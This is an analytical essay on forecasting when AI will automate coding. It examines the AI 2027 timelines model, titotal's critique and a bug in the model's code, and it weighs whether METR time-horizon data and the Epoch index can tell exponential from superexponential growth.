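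The next table gives the time from April 2025 to each forecaster's threshold, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It leaves out the extra months for cost and speed, and any effect of AI on the speed of research. Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings away, and Lifland's is just over sixteen.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 1.5 working months | Months to 10 working years | Months to infinity |
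|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | never |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% less | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

On the exponential curve, Jurkovic's threshold is reached around the start of 2029 and Lifland's in May 2031. With 10% shortening, the dates are September 2027 and May 2028. That change moves Lifland's date three years earlier and narrows the gap between the two dates from 28 months to 8. With 20% shortening, the gap is less than two months.

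Lifland allows an enormous range for his threshold. Raising it from 10 working years to 1,200 adds 31 months on the exponential but only four on the 10% curve, so the date on that curve depends little on how capable a superhuman coder must be. It still depends heavily on the length of the first doubling, because every figure in the table scales with it. The 10% curve reaches infinity after 25 months if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and after 90 months if it takes 9.

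### Research that speeds itself up

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI to speed up AI research well before a superhuman coder exists, so they convert these months into fewer calendar months. They attribute half of progress to better algorithms, which AI can accelerate, and half to more computing power, which it can't accelerate in this part of the model. Algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, it reaches 8.5 times its 2024 speed in Lifland's forecast and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's.

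The simulation applies this acceleration regardless of which curve it has picked, so even the "exponential" case is superexponential in calendar time, which titotal considered misleading. The AI Futures Project has since added a note that the labels refer to growth before any automation of research.

The code made the multiplier higher between its two end points than Lifland intended. He meant the *excess* over 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, so that halfway along, the multiplier would be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. After averaging with computing power, overall progress at the halfway point was about twice as fast as in 2024, instead of the 1.4 times Lifland had intended.

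Over the full path, the coded rule cuts the calendar time to 52% of what it would be at the 2024 pace, and the intended rule cuts it to 65%. Lifland's estimate on the exponential is 73 months, plus 4 for cost and speed. The coded rule shortens that 77-month total to about 40 months, and the intended rule shortens it to about 50. On the superexponential, 41 months become 21 under the coded rule and 27 under the intended one.

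titotal exposed the problem by running the rule backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic work by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that this was a bug, and the group paid titotal $500. Correcting it alone moved the median arrival date back by about nine months. Together with other changes, several of which another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

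### Why would each doubling be quicker than the last?

One argument for the superexponential curve is that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later doubling takes about 63% as long as the earlier one. *AI 2027* estimates that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones, which roughly matches the rule.

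titotal doubts this even for humans. An amateur can often get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

In its response, the AI Futures Project added that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge of many separate kinds, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand would mostly take the ability to plan, break a project into parts, and notice and correct mistakes. These abilities are useful repeatedly within a project and carry over to others, so an AI that improves at them should improve at most long tasks together. This is plausible, but it supports faster doublings at long horizons much better than at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial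 somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, and they suggested that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones.

A second argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would seem to have an infinite time horizon. A curve can only get from 15 minutes to infinity in finite time by growing faster than an exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in a footnote in April 2025 but didn't rely on it. They pointed out that METR scores AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person. As long as success keeps falling with task length, an AI can be far better than any human and still succeed less than 80% of the time on long enough tasks. In METR's success curve, the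 horizon is infinite only if the slope β reaches zero.

The group later gave the argument much more weight. In its response, it considers what horizon human coders would have if they worked 100 times faster. Suppose one person has a 2% chance of finishing some very long task in the normal time. The fast coders could make 100 attempts in that time, and if the attempts were independent and the coders could recognise a success, they would succeed 87% of the time. Their 80% horizon could therefore be infinite even though no single attempt is reliable. Both conditions are demanding, because attempts at a hard project tend to fail for the same reasons and it isn't always obvious whether a project of many years has succeeded.

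Other readers reject an infinite horizon as the end point. titotal observes that, taken literally, it means a task that would take a person infinite time. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could finish in a lifetime, which an exponential curve can reach.

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it need not follow this formula. Growth could stay close to exponential until the horizon is several years and only then bend upwards. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is conceivable, though its best guess is that the bend would show earlier. The shortening could also vary, with each doubling 3% shorter than the last now and 30% shorter later, instead of 10% shorter throughout. The date depends on the size of this effect and the horizon at which it begins, and neither can be inferred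 from the claim that the horizon eventually becomes infinite.

Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster doubling time in METR's data since 2024, but warned that it rested on few data points. titotal replied that the speed-up could equally be a one-off boost or a faster exponential, and fitted another superexponential curve that had no singularity and matched the data just as well. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and relies mainly on the conceptual arguments.

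It completely dropped another argument from the April text, which had cited shorter delays between training and release as a further sign of superexponential growth. The delay appeared to have fallen from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to one month for xAI's Grok 3. titotal showed that a shrinking delay instead means capabilities improved more slowly than the chart suggests. If the older model existed seven months before its release and the newer one only one month before, the real gap between them was six months longer than the gap between their release dates.

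### Fifteen nanoseconds

Every superexponential run in the April version fixed the shortening rate at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. titotal called it "crazy" to leave the shortening rate without any uncertainty, and the table above supports the objection, since raising the rate from 5% to 20% brings Lifland's date forward from 51 months to 22. When Lifland added uncertainty to the rate in May 2025, the median moved by only one month. This is mildly reassuring about the median but doesn't settle the objection, because the spread of dates can widen without moving the median, and the result depends on how wide a range he allowed.

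The fixed starting horizon matters less. Doubling it brings forward the date of reaching Lifland's threshold by 4.5 months on the exponential curve and by less than a month on the 10% curve. titotal illustrated this insensitivity with the example of a Reddit user who changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved from 2027 in the published forecasts to 2035.

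Both results follow from the formula. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings. On the exponential curve, these take an extra 161 months, which accounts for the later median. On the 10% curve, they all finish before month 45, so Jurkovic's threshold moves only from month 29, and Lifland's from month 37, to just before month 45. Research speed-ups and short draws for the first doubling then make many of those runs reach the threshold earlier.

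The AI Futures Project answers that the user changed the starting horizon and should have changed the first doubling time too. If doublings get quicker as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much slower doubling. The correct adjustment shifts the whole curve to the right. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going back 36 doublings gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 159 years. This is a good answer to the claim that the curve is absurd. It also means that the first doubling time and the shortening rate are tied to a particular horizon, so a forecaster who updates the starting horizon when a new model comes out must also update the first doubling time. Using a longer horizon with the old doubling time would leave out part of the acceleration that the curve assumes.

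### Running the curve backwards

The same consistency allows a test against past data, and titotal complained that the superexponential case failed it badly. In METR's data, OpenAI's GPT-3, from mid-2020, has an 80% horizon of about two seconds, which is 8.8 doublings below 15 minutes. If research had always run at the 2024 pace, the exponential would place a two-second horizon 40 months before April 2025, at the end of 2021, and the 10% curve would place it 69 months before, in mid-2019. The actual interval was about 58 months, so the superexponential date is about 11 months too early and the exponential date about 18 months too late.

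The coding mistake reversed that order. When run backwards, the faulty rule progressively slows research towards half its 2024 pace. With Lifland's middle values, the exponential's 40 months become about 48, closer to the truth, while the superexponential's 69 become about 110, which is far worse. titotal was therefore right that the published curve did not match the past, but the speed-up rule caused the mismatch, not the 10% shortening.

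The AI Futures Project reports the same reversal in its own comparison. After the correction, the superexponential fits the past much better. The exponential fits the three earliest points worse and the points from 2024 onwards better. The group admits that the good fit is partly luck, since nobody had tested the model this way before publication. It also gives less weight to models as early as GPT-3, because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks. With so few points left, the improved fit does little more than justify keeping the curve as a candidate.

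Many readers judged the forecast by a graph in *AI 2027* that did not come from the simulation. Its curve led to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. After titotal questioned the graph, Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The group later found that the graph's code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm*. The resulting curve lay at the edge of the simulated paths and gave higher horizons for 2025 than the central path did.

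Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had compared new AI models with this graph and said the results were consistent with their prediction. The AI Futures Project responds that the central simulated path would have made the new data look even better for its forecast. That may be true, but people who checked new AI models against the graph were not testing the forecasting model described in *Timelines Forecast*.

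### The model its authors preferred

Lifland put more weight on a second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR. It then adds the time needed to extend AI's time horizon to about a month and to overcome each further obstacle between test problems and real work. Lifland's middle estimates were 18 months for the time horizon, 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for running several projects at once, 1.7 for the specialised work of AI companies, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These estimates assume the 2024 pace of progress, and the model again shortens them to account for AI's help with research.

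The superexponential matters less here, and judgment matters more, because much of the path now consists of fixed additions. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the level of the best humans. Their curve reached 1.5 in 2026. titotal found that fitting the ceiling to the data would have placed it just above the current scores, so the curve would never have reached 1.5.

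The simulation drew from date ranges that the forecasters had chosen, rather than using the fitted date. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland describes these ranges as informed by the fit, and the text now makes that clearer. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch used their own estimates in the same model and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

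titotal's general verdict is that a model with this many parts and so little data behind it can't support important decisions. The full time-horizon model has about nine parameters, and METR's series then had 11 points. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to act on some view of the timing anyway, for example when they decide whether to start law school, and that an explicit flawed model is better than intuition alone. The reply is reasonable as a defence of building the model. It gives no reason to trust a particular date. And the usual danger of having too many parameters, that they will fit noise in the data, is not quite the problem here, because the forecasters chose most of the values instead of fitting them. The problem is that the 11 points do very little to restrict what they could choose.

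### Later versions

In the May 2025 version, growth can become superexponential partway through a run rather than only from the start. In 25% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last from the start, and in 10% each takes longer. In most of the others, growth starts out exponential and becomes superexponential at a longer horizon that the program picks at random. titotal correctly objected that a recent speed-up in the data can't justify a switch that hasn't happened yet. But the argument about long tasks does support a later switch, and Lifland made the change because he considers the case for superexponential growth stronger at longer horizons.

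The May version's assumption of diminishing returns had more effect. Under this assumption, total research effort has to double for each equal step of progress. This moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later, out of a total shift of 18 months.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old ones, largely because it predicts less help from AI before then.

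It also changes the unit of progress. The April model let the horizon grow with months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the new one uses "effective compute" for the same purpose. Effective compute is the amount of computation that developers would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of a fixed date, so it rises both when they use more hardware and when they find better algorithms. If the first doubling of the horizon takes τ factors of ten of effective compute and each later doubling takes *d* times as much as the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

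$$\tau+d\tau+d^2\tau+\cdots=\frac{\tau}{1-d}$$

The constant *d*, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", is 1 minus the shortening rate. The authors' median was 0.92, or 8% shortening, which puts the singularity at 12.5τ factors of ten. In the April example, 8% shortening would have made the wait for Lifland's threshold 42 months instead of 37. The calendar date of the singularity depends on how fast companies add computing power and improve their algorithms. It comes later if investment slows and earlier if AI takes over more of the research.

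The model remains extremely sensitive to *d*. Changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, according to a note by Thomas Kwa that METR (2026) published in January. Kwa accepts that AGI would probably have an infinite horizon and that growth should eventually become superexponential.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and uses more direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to find the assumption responsible for a date, but doesn't by itself make the date more accurate.

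The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's newer test suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In August the AI Futures Project also added evidence on how much AI speeds up its users and how much revenue AI companies earn. The original version had relied on time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Measures of usefulness at work avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting a horizon of months or years, but the forecaster still has to decide how much usefulness amounts to full automation.

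### Is the simulation Bayesian?

The 2025 simulation looks Bayesian because it produces a probability for each year. In each run, the program draws a value for each uncertain input from the forecaster's stated range, picks a type of growth, and calculates when the superhuman coder arrives. The probability for 2027 is the share of runs in which it arrives that year.

Statisticians call this a prior predictive simulation. It shows what the forecaster's beliefs about the inputs imply for the date, but it doesn't use Bayes' rule to compare each set of inputs with the evidence. METR's measurements affect the result only by informing the forecasters' choice of ranges. Lifland and Jurkovic looked at doubling times of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months and settled on 4.5. They chose their probabilities of 45% and 40% for superexponential growth in the same informal way.

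The simulation keeps runs at full weight even when they fit past measurements badly. For example, on the 10% curve, ignoring research speed-ups, a first doubling of 2.5 months makes the formula put a two-second horizon in early 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 reached it. With a first doubling of 9 months, the formula puts it in 2013, more than six years too early. A Bayesian would multiply each run's weight by the probability of METR's measurements given that run's inputs. Both runs would then have less influence on the forecast, unless she thought the early measurements were nearly worthless.

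The comparison would also make the inputs depend on one another. A curve that starts with a three-month doubling matches GPT-3's date only if each doubling is about 14% shorter than the last, and it then reaches infinity in under two years. A curve that starts with a six-month doubling needs a reduction of about 2% per doubling and reaches infinity in about 27 years. The April version used 10% in both cases.

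In later versions, past data had more influence, but still through the authors' judgment. They chose a median *d* of 0.92 partly because a value such as 0.7 fit the earlier data poorly. A likelihood also counts poor fit against a value, but they used the fit to choose the centre of a range rather than to weight the individual runs. When new measurements came in for the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised some of their estimates by judgment. A Bayesian calculation would have fixed the size of those revisions in advance, based on the probability of the new horizons under each value of *d*.

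## Can the measurements tell exponential from superexponential growth?

To show how little one could conclude from METR's data, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the 11 measurements of the 80% horizon available in 2025. The first uses the *AI 2027* formula. In its best fit, the horizon starts at 9.5 minutes and first doubles in 4.6 months, and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", also starts at 9.5 minutes but completes 2.17*t* + 0.1*t*² doublings in *t* years, so its rate begins at 2.17 doublings a year and rises by 0.2 every year. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and titotal found a negligible difference in how well they fit.

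The table gives the horizon each formula produces, counting years from the start of the simulation in 2025.

| Years from start | *AI 2027* formula | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | about 800 working years | 1.2 working months |
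| 5 | past infinity | 10 working months |

The *AI 2027* formula reaches infinity after 4.6 years, just before 2030, when quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

The curves match over the past because both had a doubling time of about ten months in 2020 and about five in 2025. They then diverge because quadexp speeds up as time passes, while in the *AI 2027* formula each doubling is shorter than the last, so faster growth brings the next speed-up sooner. Three years after the start, quadexp doubles every 4.3 months and the *AI 2027* formula every 1.7.

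titotal then drew six curves that could each claim to fit the data, without endorsing any of them. The dates are for the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | Assumption | 1.5 working months | 10 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Jurkovic's middle values, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
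| New normal | Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Steady acceleration, fitted to all the points | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR | Exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have already predicted too much growth. The latest models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about one working week, and their 80% horizons must be shorter still. The other four curves remain possible, and their forecasts differ by years. Some of them fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore certain points. For the hyperexponential, the reason is that the earliest models were too weak to count, and for the new normal, it is that everything before 2024 followed a different trend. These reasons aren't absurd, but a forecaster who can choose both the data and the curve can get almost any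 date.

### Four shapes in one Bayesian model

A more formal comparison comes from Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). METR first estimates a horizon for each AI system and then fits a line through the horizons. Moss estimates everything together, using a method that examiners developed to compare students and exam questions. In its standard form, the chance *p* that system *j* succeeds at task *i* follows

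$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i(\theta_j-b_i)$$

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Moss then assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, plus a random amount for each task. Ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for each system.

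The random part of difficulty is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

Moss tried four trends in ability. A linear trend makes the horizon grow exponentially, and a quadratic one makes it grow superexponentially. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating trend levels off. The data came from METR's current suite and ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Here are the dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for an automated coder. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, so under the model each date has a 95% probability of falling inside its range.

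| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Going from one month to 125 years requires about ten and a half doublings, which take almost four years on the linear trend and about two years on the quadratic.

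All four models fit the data about equally well. Moss scored each model by leaving out part of the data, predicting it from the rest, and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss counts as a tie. The models' predicted probabilities of success were also almost equally accurate.

If this test leaves out one task result at a time, as such scores normally do, it is a weak test of how well each trend predicts systems that don't exist yet, which is what a forecaster needs to know. When one of GPT-5.2's results is missing, we can still estimate its ability from its other results, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. The tie therefore doesn't prove that the four trends would forecast equally well, but the score gives no reason to prefer one.

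When the evidence is about equally probable under every trend, a forecaster's posterior weights stay close to her prior weights. Two forecasters could therefore both use Moss's calculation correctly and reach different forecasts. One who starts with 25% on each trend ends with about 25% on the horizon never reaching 125 years, and spreads nearly all the rest between mid-2028 and late 2033. Another who rules out saturation and puts 90% on the quadratic will expect the horizon to reach 125 years around the start of 2030.

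The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the human time for each task as known exactly. METR's public files don't include the separate timings needed to correct this.

### A singularity date that the data did not move

Moss also tried a trend with a finite-time singularity, meaning that the horizon becomes infinite on some date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior.

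By Bayes' rule, the posterior over singularity dates differs from the prior only if the measurements are more probable under some dates than under others. Here, with its other parameters adjusted, the curve could pass through the existing points whether the singularity came early or late, so the Bayes factor between any two plausible dates was close to 1.

This result shows that someone who assumes a singularity can't find its date from these measurements. It isn't evidence for or against a singularity. The program will still print a date with an interval, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. That date would mostly reflect the priors, which Moss let AI coding assistants choose. Moss did not check how the results change with different priors, and expected the choice to matter little given the amount of data. That expectation is reasonable for the abilities of individual systems,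 but not for the singularity date.

### Do the older models settle it?

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the curves other than the exponential would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the exponential and a power law that grows only slightly faster.

In response, Moss added the older measurements and ran the models again. Their scores then differed by at most about 3 points, too little to show which model was best. The added data also showed a bend shortly before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), which a single smooth curve fit poorly. Moss prefers to leave the older AI models out of a forecast.

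Excluding the early years removes most of the evidence about whether growth has been speeding up for a long time. But including them means combining two sets of measurements, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it introduced the current suite. Kwa's point counts more against curves that accelerate strongly throughout than against growth that was close to exponential for years and then became faster. METR's doubling times of 196 days from 2019 and 89 days from 2024 also suggest this later speedup.

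### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on which of two definitions is used when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon could be the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gets 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

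Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits its curve to every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Moss withdrew the claim that METR uses the first definition, but didn't accept that it uses the second. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model using the second definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were too short because they were calculated from a mix of tasks that people had been timed completing and tasks whose length someone had only estimated. Errors in those estimates look like extra variation in difficulty.

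The factor of ten is therefore doubtful, but it has little effect on the shape of growth. Switching from the first definition to the second delays the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear trend, 10 months on the quadratic and 12 months on the power law. On the second definition, the linear trend reaches 125 years in August 2034 and the quadratic in December 2030, a difference of 44 months.

### How much would one more measurement tell us?

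We can calculate how strongly a new measurement would favour one curve over another. Suppose the horizon is now 60 minutes and a forecaster gives even odds to exponential and superexponential growth. Under both hypotheses the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months, and if it is superexponential, each takes 10% less time than the last.

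She also needs the size of the measurement error. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top is 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 0.9 doublings.

If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the Bayes factor in favour of the superexponential is

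$$\exp\left(\frac{(x-e)^2-(x-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *x* is the number of doublings the new reading shows, *e* and *s* are the numbers that the exponential and the superexponential predict, and σ is the standard error. If the reading falls exactly on the superexponential, *x* equals *s*, and only the gap between the two predictions matters.

| Months from now | Exponential | Superexponential | Gap in doublings | Probability of superexponential after a reading exactly on it |
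|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | 0.28 | 51% |
| 18 | 16 hours | 29 hours | 0.85 | 61% |
| 24 | 40 hours | 150 hours | 1.90 | 90% |

After a year, a reading exactly on the superexponential curve raises her probability that growth is superexponential from 50% to 51%. Real readings will often miss the curve, so even if growth is superexponential, the 12-month reading has a 44% chance of landing closer to the exponential, and the 18-month reading has a 32% chance.

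The evidence becomes strong only after two years, when the forecaster would have to distinguish a time horizon of 40 hours from one of 150 hours. METR's current suite can't do that because it has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's new suite has longer tasks and could help if the measurements are precise enough at that length.

Some of the assumptions in this illustration favor the test, and others work against it. The error of 0.9 doublings comes from METR's older suite. The interval for Opus 4.5 is narrower on the current suite and implies an error of about 0.54 doublings. With that error, the probabilities become 53% after 12 months and 78% after 18.

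The forecaster could also combine readings from several models. Five independent readings like the 18-month one would bring her to 90%. But METR tests models on many of the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit current AI systems, all five readings will be too high. Correlated readings like these can provide much less evidence than independent ones. METR points out that the correlation also makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because an error common to two models cancels when we look at the growth from one to the other.

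The two curves are easiest to tell apart if the forecaster already knows the first doubling time. If she doesn't, an exponential that doubles every 4.1 months exactly matches the superexponential's prediction at 12 months, and one that doubles every 3.7 months matches its prediction at 18 months. Published estimates of METR's doubling time differ by more than that. She would need several readings, spread over enough time to show the doubling time changing.

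### The newest points are the least secure

Random error can hide acceleration, while a bias that affects only the most capable models could create the appearance of it. In March 2026, METR published a check of its own methods and reported several possible biases of this kind. METR focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was therefore closest to the upper end of the task suite.

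| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks and the same correction | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model a better record on short tasks makes its horizon shorter, which looks paradoxical. Under the standard formula, a strong model should succeed almost every time on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 sometimes fails them. The fit accommodates those failures by making success fall more gradually as tasks get longer. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

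METR also tried other formulas for the success curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting used the same rate of fall-off for every AI system, and it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours.

The reduction on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that are all public. Opus 4.6 scored far better on these than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can change the horizon estimate.

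Errors in task lengths matter most for the shape of the trend. METR estimates that 80% of its guessed lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because overestimates put more tasks in that group than underestimates do. Success at these tasks therefore inflates a model's measured horizon. METR found that this had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, but that correcting for it could reduce Opus 4.6's by 25% to 40%. It stresses that the correction is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

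An error like that bends the curve upwards at its end. Reducing 12 hours to 7.6 removes about two-thirds of a doubling, which is more than twice the gap between the exponential and superexponential curves after 12 months in the example above. METR's alternative estimates all fall within its published confidence interval for the model, but a forecaster who fits a curve to the central estimates alone could mistake a bias in one or two points for a change in the law of growth.

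### Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability

Even with perfect measurements, equal steps on METR's chart can take very different amounts of extra ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by one unit a year, that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires half a unit, and that raising it from 30 minutes to five hours requires a whole unit. The first tenfold rise takes six months and the second takes twelve, so progress appears to slow down on the chart even though ability has risen steadily. If tasks of several weeks turned out to be about as hard as tasks of several months, steady progress would make the horizon rise sharply when systems reached that range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain new flat or steep stretches, and that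 checks built on METR's usual formula wouldn't detect them.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, and their own results limit how much of any speed-up the flat stretch can explain. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which partly smooths over the flat stretch in its published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. Any speed-up on METR's chart therefore appears in their ability estimates too.

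Ability has no natural unit. The formula that converts ability into a chance of success also determines the spacing between systems, and another formula could keep the systems in the same order while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. Whether growth is superexponential therefore has a definite answer for the time horizon, which is measured in hours, but not for ability in general. A forecaster who expects transformative AI at a particular horizon can work in hours, but if she is reasoning about how capable AI will be, she also has to justify her choice of ability scale.

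The tests could contribute to an apparent speed-up. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 mostly longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than the formula allows, steady progress will look faster once systems have mastered the short tasks and their scores start to depend on the longer ones. This could explain part of the speed-up in 2024, but these data do not establish that it does. The same effect could occur in any index that adds harder tests over time.

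### One change of pace or steady acceleration?

If the doubling time is shorter now than in 2020, it could have shortened a little with every doubling or changed once. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides evidence beyond METR's tasks by combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

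Since then the index has risen at a fairly constant rate. In the table published with Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Those gains work out at 12 and 14 points a year. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year from GPT-5. The rise from 12 to 16 could be measurement error, because the 95% interval for a single model is often about 7 points wide. The estimates for models before 2023 are much less certain.

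A smooth curve can imitate this pattern closely. For idealised data that rise by exactly 8 points a year in the two years before April 2024 and by exactly 15 in the two years after, the best-fitting quadratic is never off by more than 1.3 points, which is well within the error of the real scores. But the quadratic is already rising by 18 points a year in April 2026, and by almost 25 in April 2028. By then it is 14 points above the line that continues at 15 points a year, which puts it nearly a year ahead.

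A single change in the growth rate and steady acceleration both fit such data better than a single exponential does, but the data can't easily separate the two. Someone who fitted only an exponential and a steadily accelerating curve would correctly reject the exponential, but might also conclude that growth will keep speeding up. Adding the hypothesis that the rate changed once removes most of the support for that conclusion.

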